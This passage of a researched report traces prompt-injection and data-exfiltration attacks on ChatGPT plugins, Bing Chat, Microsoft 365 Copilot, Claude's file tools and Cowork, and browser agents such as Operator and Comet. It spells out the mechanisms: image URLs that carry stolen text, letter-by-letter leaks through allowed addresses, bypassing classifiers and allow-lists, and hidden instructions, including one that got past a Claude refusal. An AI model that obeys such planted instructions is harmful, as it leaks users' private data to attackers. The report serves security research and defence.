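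A plugin can receive personal information that a user gave ChatGPT earlier in the conversation, as happened with a travel plugin called Magic. Its developer had included an instruction that ChatGPT need not ask for personal information. Iqbal and colleagues first gave ChatGPT a name, email address, date of birth and some health problems, then asked it to arrange a trip. ChatGPT sent all of these details to Magic, since the developer's instruction applied only to asking for new information.

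Iqbal and colleagues also found violations that a reviewer could have spotted easily. OpenAI banned the words "ChatGPT" and "plugin" from descriptions, yet the education company edX used both. Another plugin included instructions to ChatGPT in its replies, which OpenAI had specifically prohibited. One employee reportedly reviewed every plugin. The researchers did not test the review by submitting a malicious plugin, because doing so might have harmed real users.

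The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but decided that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that users and plugins were at risk as well as the platform. At least one plugin developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

Iqbal and colleagues recommended that OpenAI host the plugins' code, so that developers could not change it after review, and run each plugin in its own sandbox with clear rules for sharing data. Phone and browser makers had already adopted similar measures. Iqbal and colleagues' counts depend on their judgement of what was risky, and don't show that anyone was harmed. But together with Rehberger's tests, the counts are good evidence that the review did not reliably enforce OpenAI's rules.

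OpenAI and plugin developers handled more familiar flaws much better. Salt Security found several ways to steal data or take over accounts through plugins, according to SecurityWeek. One was a weakness in how some plugins used OAuth, which an analyst quoted by TechTarget called "a well-trod problem". BetaNews' *Flaws in ChatGPT extensions allowed access to sensitive data* reports that OpenAI and the developers quickly fixed everything Salt had found, and that there was no sign that criminals had exploited the flaws. The OAuth flaw had a known remedy, which was to check the address that receives a user's credentials, whereas prompt injection had none, and isolating plugins from one another would have meant redesigning the product.

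### The flag for consequential actions

In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone could make without writing code. A GPT could connect to outside services through "actions", which were structured much like plugins. Developers could add a flag to each operation to mark whether it was consequential, as booking and paying for a hotel room would be. The software blogger lornajane recommended the flag in *Add OpenAI flags to OpenAPI descriptions* (2023) as protection against overwritten data and unexpected bills.

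According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, developers can flag an operation as consequential or not consequential. ChatGPT must ask the user to confirm a consequential operation every time. For an operation flagged as not consequential, ChatGPT offers an "always allow" button, which lets the user skip later confirmations. If the developer sets no flag, ChatGPT treats GET requests as not consequential and all other requests as consequential.

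This was closer to what Rehberger had wanted. ChatGPT's own software now asked for confirmation, so the protection no longer depended on every developer building an approval page. The default also covered operations whose developers had never thought about the problem. Microsoft adopted the same flag for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

But the default relied on the distinction between reading and changing data that Rehberger had criticised. Fetching an email is normally a GET request, so users who had once clicked "always allow" would get no warning when a web page triggered it. Developers could also mark a risky operation as harmless. In the forum thread *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, developers tired of repeated prompts found they could do this even for POST requests, which send data to a server and often change something there. OpenAI's 2026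 help page *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking every time to approving low-risk actions automatically, an example of the later decline in user confirmation.

### Why OpenAI withdrew plugins

OpenAI phased plugins out over about five months. It took them off ChatGPT's home screen on 6 November 2023, the day it announced GPTs, and just before Christmas it emailed plugin developers to suggest they build GPTs instead, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*. From 19 March 2024 users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them, and existing conversations ended on 9 April, as OpenAI had announced in a forum notice, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*.

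OpenAI said it ended plugins because users and developers preferred GPTs. The plugin store had just over 1,000 plugins, while the new GPT Store had hundreds of thousands of GPTs. According to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI also said that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins and included improvements that plugin users had requested.

A company has an obvious interest in presenting a closure this way, but there is earlier evidence of weak demand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met a group of developers in the spring of 2023, and one of them, Raza Habib, published an account called *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*. Altman told the group that usage suggested plugins, except for browsing, did not yet have "product-market fit", meaning that not enough people wanted them. He thought many companies that had asked for their apps inside ChatGPT really wanted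 ChatGPT inside their apps. OpenAI later had the account taken down, which makes it less likely that Altman was giving a prepared excuse. His remark was public by 8 June, less than three weeks after the email demonstration and long before the closure.

Willison used ChatGPT's browsing and code tools daily but had not found a third-party plugin worth keeping. Rickard, in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, suggested that GPT-4 often chose the wrong plugin or failed to use several in succession. He also thought chat was the wrong way to use many services, because people who know what they want can get it with a few clicks on a website.

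There is less evidence that security concerns led OpenAI to favour GPTs over plugins. Gizmodo suggested that they may have been part of the reason, after researchers told Wired that attackers could use plugins to steal chat histories and personal information, but it cited no statement from OpenAI. Security may also have contributed indirectly if approval steps like Zapier's put people off, but the evidence for that is one developer's complaint.

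Weak demand explains the end of plugins better than fear of prompt injection does, mainly because OpenAI went on to offer similar connections through GPTs. If fear of prompt injection had driven the decision, OpenAI would probably have stopped letting ChatGPT read private accounts alongside untrusted text, or at least isolated one service from another. The researchers' warnings probably influenced the confirmation flag OpenAI added, which addresses the weakness they had publicised, but there is little sign that the warnings ended the product. Zapier now directs former users of its plugin to a newer connection that gives AI models access to more than 9,000 apps.

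## Data leaks through links, images and file uploads, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, Rehberger found a way to get text out of ChatGPT using only the chat window's ability to display images, without the two plugins he needed to steal an email through ChatGPT a month later. Unlike prompt injection itself, this flaw had a known and fairly simple fix. Microsoft applied it to Bing Chat within ten weeks. OpenAI took more than eight months to make a first attempt, and researchers were still finding versions of the same leak in new products in 2026.

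### How an image can carry text out

Most chatbots write their answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and pictures. To include a picture, the model writes the picture's web address. When the chat window displays the formatted answer, the user's browser immediately requests the picture from that address, even if the user doesn't click on anything.

Many websites add text, such as a visitor's search terms, to the end of a web address, and servers commonly record every address that browsers request. Hostile text in a web page or document can therefore make a model include an image in its answer whose address points to the attacker's server and ends with part of the conversation. When the user's browser requests the image, the attacker's server records the stolen text. The server can return a transparent image one pixel wide, so the user sees an ordinary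 answer.

Automatic image loading gives a chatbot that can only write text the third part of the lethal trifecta, a way to send data out. The browser and the chat window are ordinary software, so the developer can close this leak by restricting which images they load, even if the model still follows instructions in hostile text.

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found the leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and Rehberger says he found it independently a few days later. Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* described a website that secretly added instructions to any text a visitor copied. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the instructions could make it add an invisible image to every later answer, and each image would send the visitor's latest question to the attacker.

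The attack was unreliable because ChatGPT's answers varied from one attempt to the next. Samoilenko found it easy to steal recent questions or program code but very difficult to steal passwords. A user might also notice something odd on the screen when ChatGPT was writing slowly. Samoilenko accepted that people should check what they paste, but thought it too easy to trick them. He recommended that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from showing Markdown images altogether. On 14 April, Willison (2023) drew attention to the attack in a post of the same title and called it "ingenious". Browsing and plugins soon made copying and pasting unnecessary because they let ChatGPT fetch the hostile text itself.

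### Microsoft's block and OpenAI's refusal

Rehberger reported the leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI the next day. His demonstration for Microsoft used the Bing Chat sidebar in the Edge browser. A web page contained both a secret and some hostile text, which an outsider could have added in a comment or an advertisement. Bing Chat immediately came under the control of the hostile text. Two conversation turns later, it displayed a picture whose address contained a summary of the page and the conversation, including the secret.

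Microsoft acknowledged the problem and told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed it, according to Embrace The Red. In a later post he dates the fix to May, so Microsoft may have closed the leak some weeks before telling him. The fix relied at least partly on a Content Security Policy, a list that a website sends to the browser limiting where it can load pictures from. Bing Chat's list had four addresses, all belonging to Microsoft. The browser enforces the list whatever the model writes, so this was a deterministic control. Bing Chat could no longer display pictures from the rest of the web, but it could still show the ones it created.

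OpenAI marked the report "won't fix", as Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, although he rated the flaw "High" on the standard severity scale. OpenAI had no bug bounty when he made contact, so he argued his case by email. Anthropic had fixed the leak in Claude by the time Microsoft fixed a similar one in Azure AI Playground, a site where developers try out models, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*.

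The delay probably made the problem harder for OpenAI to fix. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, Rehberger argued that a fix would have been easy in April 2023. More and more plugins had since come to rely on ChatGPT loading images from their servers, and a block as strict as Microsoft's would have broken them.

### The address check in ChatGPT

During a live demonstration by Rehberger in December 2023, a volunteer's ChatGPT conversation arrived on his server. The next day he found that OpenAI had started to address the leak. ChatGPT's web page now sent each image's address to OpenAI for a safety check before displaying the image. If the check returned "unsafe", the browser never contacted the outside server.

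Rehberger tested the check with 36 addresses on his own website, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, as he reported in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. The address for "a" passed but the one for "d" did not, and he could not work out why. He could still use the approved addresses to send out a short message one letter at a time, which he demonstrated with the word "hi". This was slow, and OpenAI might have noticed the pattern in its records, but it was fast enough for an attacker who wanted a short password or a diagnosis.

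Willison (2023), commenting on Rehberger's post, welcomed the fix but found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI had not blocked all outside pictures. OpenAI's method let users still see pictures from across the web, but outsiders couldn't judge it. Rehberger had to guess at OpenAI's criteria from the results, whereas anyone with a browser could read Microsoft's list of four addresses. He hoped that OpenAI wasn't relying on a language model alone to decide.

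The check also worked only in versions of ChatGPT that requested a result from OpenAI. The iPhone app didn't, and Rehberger found that the Mac app released in 2024 didn't either. He combined this gap with ChatGPT's new memory feature to make the Mac app leak one conversation after another. He had pointed out in December 2023 that a check on OpenAI's own servers would protect every app at once.

In October 2024 Rehberger reported several ways around the check. One relied on windows.net, a Microsoft domain that ChatGPT treated as safe. Microsoft rents out storage there to the public, so an attacker can open an account and read the logs of every request sent to it. Rehberger found a similar weakness at apache.org, a software foundation's domain.

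Some of these routes still worked ten months later. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* showed that a hostile PDF could make ChatGPT send a user's recent conversations to Rehberger's storage account. The leak was now more serious than in 2023, because OpenAI had begun adding information from past chats to the model's input. Rehberger had asked OpenAI about the fix several times over the previous month without getting an update. He published the demonstration but withheld the attack text. OpenAI tightened the check around this time, and the routes he had demonstrated stopped working.

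### The web index and the leak that remains

Attackers could still send data one letter at a time. In January 2026 *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* described ZombieAgent, an attack in which the security company Radware gave ChatGPT a ready-made set of addresses that differed only in their last character. After an earlier attack, OpenAI had restricted the addresses ChatGPT could open, but it had not ruled out adding a single letter. OpenAI responded to ZombieAgent by limiting the links that ChatGPT could open from emails, partly by checking whether they appeared in a public index.

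OpenAI explained this approach on 28 January in a blog post and a paper called *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. It had decided to judge each full address instead of the website it belonged to. OpenAI argued that a list of trusted websites was not enough because many reputable sites will redirect a visitor to another address, and that a strict list would produce so many false alarms that people would learn to click through the warnings.

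The method relies on a crawler, a program that explores the public web as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds, without access to anyone's conversations. Before ChatGPT opens a page or loads a picture by itself, its software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If so, ChatGPT may load it, since an address that already existed on the public web is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. If not, the software either directs the model to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation and lets them decide whether to open it.

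This stops the original attack, because an address with someone's medical history added to the end won't be in the index if nobody published it before the model wrote it. The rule is also much easier to explain than the 2023 check, and it doesn't depend on the reputation of windows.net or any other domain.

A small leak remains because the model can still choose which public pages to open. If an attacker's website has 36 ordinary pages in the index, and hostile text assigns a letter or digit to each one, the model can spell out a name by opening the matching pages in order. None of the addresses contains anything private, so they all pass, but the attacker can read the name from the sequence of visits. With 1,296 pages (36 times 36), each visit could convey two characters.

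Rehberger had described this trick in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it in the paper. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he called the new method a significant improvement, though "not a solved problem". An attacker now needs suitable pages already in the index. The attacker may also receive requests out of order, or miss some because a browser that has stored a page may not request it again. He suggested preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in one session, which would make it harder to send words with repeated letters. He also warned that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and leave it out of new features, as had happened with the phone and Mac apps.

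Anthropic chose a different rule for the web-fetching tool it gave developers in September 2025. Claude could not compose its own addresses and could open only those that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results. In *Claude API*, Willison (2025) found the approach interesting, and Anthropic warned that some risk remained.

The weakness was that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter that led to another page of letters. He included instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by navigating through the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links (Willison, 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*). The site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so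 a person checking the page would not have seen it.

OpenAI's index would have made this attack harder, because its crawler would have had to find the pages first. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by preventing the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. This protection is strong and deterministic, but it leaves Claude less able to explore a website.

Neither company's rule makes the content of a page trustworthy. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Permiso, a security company, had found that ChatGPT automatically loaded images from web pages it summarised and presented the pages' links as clickable parts of its own answer. An attacker could use this to send people to a fraudulent site. OpenAI had said in January that its check covered only data leaks through web addresses, and that a page might still contain misleading or manipulative content.

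### The same leak in other products

By the end of 2024, Rehberger had found and reported the image leak in eleven products, including five from Google, and he called it one of the most common security flaws in applications built on language models. Willison has collected later examples in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, and *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes another. Some of the products below leaked data through links or other web requests as well as images.

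| Product | Made public | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, xAI's chatbot | December 2024 | Discussed the reports for weeks, then closed them as "Informational" |
| Claude's iPhone app | December 2024 | Fixed the leak |
| GitLab Duo, an assistant for programmers | May 2025 | Restricted links and pictures to trusted domains |
| Salesforce Agentforce, which handles sales enquiries | September 2025 | Corrected its list of allowed domains and blocked links to untrusted ones |
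| Google Antigravity, a programming tool | November 2025 | Called the image leak intended behaviour; listed data theft as a known issue it was working to fix |
| HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chatbot | After a private report on 1 December 2025 | Did not respond before publication |

The Salesforce case shows how a browser rule like Bing Chat's can fail over time. Salesforce allowed pictures only from a list of domains, but one domain's registration had expired, and researchers at Noma Security re-registered it. They then submitted hostile text through an ordinary enquiry form. When an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry, it sent customers' email addresses to the researchers' server.

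Antigravity's default list of approved domains let its browser visit webhook.site, a service where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. Both products enforced their lists correctly, but an outsider could receive data at one of the approved domains.

A chatbot's developer may not control the app that displays its answers. Messaging services such as Slack and Telegram often fetch a preview of any link in a message, which sends the link's address to the outside server, just as loading a picture does. PromptArmor warned in February 2026 that people who talk to agents through these services can have their data leaked before they click on anything.

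### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot searches a worker's email, files and internal chats for material relevant to a question, then adds what it finds to the model's input. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. In January 2025 they reported to Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot leak any confidential material it had gathered.

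Microsoft had four safeguards against such an attack, and the email got past them all. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how each one failed.

A classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injection, checked incoming text. Aim wrote the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia says such classifiers need a lot of training data because hostile instructions can take so many forms, and that good examples are scarce.

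Copilot's software also removed outside links and images from answers, but only if they were written in the usual Markdown syntax. Aim used another syntax that Markdown allows. A link written this way would have required the victim to click, but an image would load by itself.

The browser rule should then have blocked the picture. Microsoft was using the same kind of control that had worked in Bing Chat, but the list had 29 entries instead of four, and several covered whole groups of addresses. The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents, but it required the victim to accept an invitation. They then found an address belonging to Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, that would fetch any other address on request. The browser contacted Teams, which the rule allowed, and Teams passed the stolen text to the attacker.

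Copilot normally cites the documents behind its answers, which could have alerted the victim. The email therefore included an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons.

The attack still depended on Copilot retrieving the email. Aim made this more likely by writing a long message with sections on many common office topics, such as holiday leave and training for new employees. If a worker asked Copilot about one of these topics, Copilot might then add the email to the model's input. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click a link, though they did have to use Copilot.

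Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. It attempted a repair in April and found further problems in May, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. That plausibly explains some of the delay, but Microsoft already knew how images could leak data because it had fixed that problem in Bing Chat two years earlier.

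Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing on 11 June 2025. Microsoft gave the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft said that no customers had been affected and that customers did not need to do anything, because it had fixed the flaw on its own servers.

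Some descriptions of EchoLeak exaggerate how new it was. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to steal data from a working product, but researchers carried out the attack. Rehberger's 2023 attacks on Bing Chat and ChatGPT had also stolen data without a click. Ravia makes a narrower claim, that earlier victims had to direct the chatbot to a hostile page or document, whereas EchoLeak's victims only had to receive an email. Aim had a reason to emphasise the danger because it sells protection for AI products. Willison saw the attack as an extended version of one that researchers had already found in a dozen products.

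EchoLeak is strong evidence that adding more safeguards doesn't necessarily prevent data theft. Aim worked through the safeguards one at a time and could keep looking until it found a gap in each. Gruss thought the lasting fix was to redesign agents to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, either in the model or in the software around it.

A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) set out its policy in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. Microsoft prefers deterministic controls to probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which only make an attack less likely to succeed. It designs its products assuming that some injections will get through. It credits Rehberger's report for prompting it to block image leaks deterministically, and says it looks for variants of every flaw researchers report. Where it can't block an action safely, it asks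 the user for consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

Microsoft's later Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, made an exception to that last rule. It could email the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because such messages seemed harmless. In May 2026 Willison reported that these messages could contain images hosted elsewhere, which leaked data when the user opened the message. An attacker could also obtain links for downloading the user's files.

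### File uploads from Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic enabled Claude to create spreadsheets, presentations and other documents by writing and running programs in a sandbox. *Claude’s new AI file creation feature ships with deep security risks* (Edwards, 2025) reported Anthropic's warning at launch that the feature "may put your data at risk". Hostile text could make Claude send out information from a conversation or a connected service, and Anthropic advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

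By default, the sandbox could contact only a short list of approved sites. Anthropic labelled the list "Package managers only" because most of the sites supplied programmers with ready-made software. But the list also included Anthropic's own service for developers, where any customer can store files.

Rehberger realised that this service would accept uploads to an attacker's account as well as the user's. In his demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document containing hostile text. Claude copied the user's last conversation into a file and uploaded it with the attacker's digital key, so the attacker could open the file. Each upload could be as large as 30 megabytes, far more than an image's web address can hold.

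The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time, apparently because the key looked suspicious. Rehberger got past this by surrounding the hostile instructions with harmless code. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* does not give the exact text he used.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October through HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports for other companies. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling the flaw a model safety issue. Rehberger objected that it was a security issue because the attack needed an adversary, whereas safety is about protecting people from accidents. He also pointed out that the default setting's name might lead users to think it was secure.

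Anthropic reversed its position on 30 October, after Rehberger had published his findings, as SecurityWeek confirmed. It told him that data theft of this kind was in scope and blamed a "process hiccup" for closing his report. Its documentation had described the general danger from the start, so the dispute was over whether this case was a flaw for Anthropic to fix or a known risk for users to manage. As a fix, Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude contact only the user's own account.

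### Claude Cowork and Superhuman

In January 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that does office tasks for people who aren't programmers and can read and change files in folders the user selects. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Cowork had the flaw Rehberger had found. Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it, according to PromptArmor, and Cowork had inherited the sandbox's access to Anthropic's file service.

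In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file that supposedly taught Claude how to analyse them. The file contained malicious instructions in tiny white letters. Claude followed them and sent the largest document it could find, a loan estimate containing personal and financial details, to the attacker's account. Cowork never asked for approval.

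The first test used Haiku, a smaller Claude model. PromptArmor then succeeded with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, in a different scenario involving customer records. Opus 4.5's greater resistance to injection was not enough to protect the files, though two demonstrations can't establish how often the attack would work.

In its launch materials, Anthropic told users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought this advice was unfair to non-programmers. PromptArmor agreed, and noted that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many keep sensitive files. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* lists similar advice from Anthropic's support page, such as limiting Claude's browser extension to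 trusted sites.

Anthropic had built Cowork in about a week and a half, with Claude Code writing all of it. In *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, The Decoder asks whether security received enough attention in that time. The short schedule may have contributed, but Rehberger had reported the flaw eleven weeks before PromptArmor's test. Anthropic could have fixed it before starting to build Cowork, or removed its file service from Cowork's allow-list.

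The Superhuman email leak, which PromptArmor made public the same month, came from a very similar mistake, approving a Google domain that an attacker could use. Superhuman fixed it quickly, according to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, and Willison praised the company for making it a high priority.

Anthropic's problem took more engineering to fix than Superhuman's. Superhuman could stop loading images from one domain and lose very little, but Anthropic's sandbox would have had to check whose account each upload was going to, a check Rehberger had already suggested in October. Superhuman also took responsibility for fixing the problem, while Anthropic was still relying on users to notice an attack.

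In March 2026, Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* described another attack that used the upload route, in an ordinary Claude chat with no outside services connected. The attack began with a link that opened Claude with hidden instructions. A weakness in Anthropic's website let the attacker disguise that link as a normal search result for Claude. According to VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data*, Anthropic had fixed the flaw that allowed the hidden instructions by the time Oasis published, but was still working on the upload route and the website. Rehberger had reported the upload route almost five months earlier.

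## Agents that operate browsers and computers, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's first browser for ChatGPT could fetch pages but not submit forms. From October 2024, AI companies released agents that could click, type and submit almost anything their users could, often in accounts the users had already logged in to. The companies knew that attackers might use hostile text to take over such an agent, and Anthropic and OpenAI said so at launch.

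### Using a screen with someone else's logins

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains how Claude operates a computer. The developer's software sends Claude the user's request and a screenshot. Claude works out how many pixels the cursor has to move across and down, then replies with an action such as clicking or typing. The software performs the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. This is the usual tool-call loop, with a mouse and keyboard as the tools. Any text on the screen enters the model's input, whoever wrote it. Agents built into a browser may also read parts of a page that people can't see.

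Whereas every plugin needed a developer to describe it for the model, an agent that can click can use a website as it stands.

An agent can also use a website through its user's login. When a person logs in, the browser stores a small piece of data called a cookie and sends it with later requests so that the site recognises the person. An agent working in the same browser sends the same cookie with its requests.

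A browser rule called the same-origin policy normally stops a program on one site from reading the user's pages on another. Chaikin and Sahib point out in *Agentic Browser Security* that this rule is useless against a hijacked agent, which can read an email on one site and type it into another just as its user could. A logged-in agent therefore has the whole lethal trifecta, and it can leak data through almost any text box on the web. OpenAI's 2023 limits would have prevented much of this, but they would also have stopped agents from submitting the forms needed for tasks such as booking a flight.

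### Anthropic's computer use

Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024. A red "Caution" box in its documentation warned that Claude would sometimes follow commands in web pages or images "even if it conflicts with the user's instructions" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*).

Anthropic had trained the model to resist such commands, but left much of the protection to developers. According to Willison (2024), the company advised them to run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the real one), limit its access to sensitive data and websites, and have a person oversee sensitive tasks. Anthropic also added classifiers that scan screenshots for prompt injections.

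Anthropic argued for releasing the feature early, while its models did not yet need the stricter safeguards it reserves for models with catastrophic risks, so that it could start dealing with safety problems "before the stakes are too high". Claude was clumsy at using a computer. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which people score 70 to 75%. While Anthropic was recording a programming demonstration, Claude stopped and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park. But clumsiness offers limited protection against hijacking, because an attacker may need only a few simple clicks.

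Rehberger showed this within days in Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, where a web page got Claude to download and run a program that gave him remote control of the computer. Claude did not follow his first instructions but followed a plainer one. When Claude couldn't find the downloaded file, it searched for it without being told to. Greshake and colleagues had tested remote control only on a mock assistant. Martin's (2024) *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, published by the security company HiddenLayer on 24 October, described another attack.

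Rehberger acknowledged that Anthropic had been open about the danger. Its advice to use a virtual machine was also sound, since an attacker who takes over an empty one gains little. That advice became harder to follow as the product spread. Briefly's *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* describes a later version that works on the user's own machine and can see anything on the screen. Anthropic blocks some apps by default, such as trading platforms, and advises against using it with sensitive data. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a later edition of the developer documentation, still warns that Claude may follow commands it finds in content.

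### OpenAI's Operator

OpenAI was slower to release its own agent, Operator. The Information reported that concern about prompt injection had delayed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024). Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same.

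Operator appeared on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for subscribers paying $200 a month. It used a browser on OpenAI's servers, where users could log in to their accounts. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the product's risks and tests, called prompt injection "an area of concern" and set out several safeguards:

- Operator refused some tasks, including bank transactions and share trading.
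- It asked for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase.
- On sensitive sites such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page.
- A second model monitored the screen and paused the agent if it suspected an injection.

In OpenAI's tests, the monitor caught 76 of 77 injection attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After one testing session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

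Operator's confirmations were a weaker safeguard than they appear. The model itself decided when to ask the user, whereas ordinary code had made that decision for GPT actions in 2023. In a test on 607 tasks, the model asked 92% of the times it should have. OpenAI had designed the confirmations mainly to catch the model's own mistakes, which were common. On 100 typical tasks, the model without safeguards made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, including sending an email to the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date.

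On launch day Willison predicted "all kinds of novel successful prompt injection style attacks". Rehberger soon demonstrated one in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, using text on a web page to send Operator into accounts where the user was logged in and make it pass private details to an outside site. It leaked an email address from Hacker News, and a home address and phone number from Booking.com. The safeguards mostly intervened when Operator was about to press a button such as "Submit", but Rehberger had found a way to collect the data before that point. When he tried to make Operator change information in an account, it almost always stopped to ask. It once changed his GitHub status without asking, but he couldn't repeat this.

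Rehberger sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before publishing. The attack worked reliably for roughly two of those weeks and then stopped, and he never learned why. He expected other attacks to get through and advised people not to give Operator access to their main email account.

### Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released its browser Comet in July 2025. An assistant in the sidebar could read the current page and the browsing history and operate the browser for the user.

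The company already knew what might go wrong because it had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the assistant that April. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes several ways a hostile page could steal a user's Gmail messages when the user asked for a summary of the page. One attack worked only because the auditors had made spelling mistakes. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent. A single failed attempt is therefore little evidence that an assistant can resist an attack.

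Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Yet on 25 July Chaikin and Sahib's team at Brave, a rival browser company, reported an attack with much the same result. A comment on Reddit contained hidden instructions. When a user asked Comet to summarise the discussion, the assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail and posted both in a reply. Anyone who saw the reply could take over the account. The attacker didn't need to own the website or know who the victim was.

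Perplexity made a first fix within two days. Brave found it incomplete the next day, concluded on 13 August that the flaw appeared to be patched, and published its findings on 20 August. Later tests showed that the fix still didn't cover this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. In October, according to PPC Land, Brave got instructions past Comet by hiding them in images as text too faint for people to notice. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) describes how other researchers got Comet to disguise data from Gmail and Google Calendar and send it out past Perplexity's checks.

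Brave's findings about Comet are credible, even though Brave was building a competing agent and had an interest in making Comet look unsafe. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and tried to fix it, and its own auditors had found a similar one.

Perplexity later wrote that Comet's access to email and banking created an "unexplored attack surface", according to The Decoder, though Trail of Bits had examined much of it before launch. By December, Comet was prompting users to confirm sensitive actions and notifying them of suspected attacks, according to Evoke Security (2025). Perplexity had also built a detector called BrowseSafe. Perplexity said that large models could detect attacks with similar precision but took more than 20 seconds per check, too long for someone waiting for a page to load.

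Chaikin and Sahib recommended that any such browser separate the user's instructions from the page's text, check each proposed action against the user's request, require approval for sensitive actions, and keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing. They argued that a browser summarising Reddit does not need to open the user's email. Brave says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of these recommendations in its own browser.

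### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic was more cautious with its extension for Google's Chrome browser. In August 2025, its *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial for 1,000 paying users and said that the company still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. In one test, an email posing as a message from the employer's security team got Claude to delete the user's mail without asking.

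Users chose which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked for permission before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some categories of site, including financial services, and also advised users to keep Claude away from legal and medical information. With these and other new safeguards, the success rate of attacks fell from 23.6% to 11.2% in "autonomous mode", where Claude asks for permission much less often.

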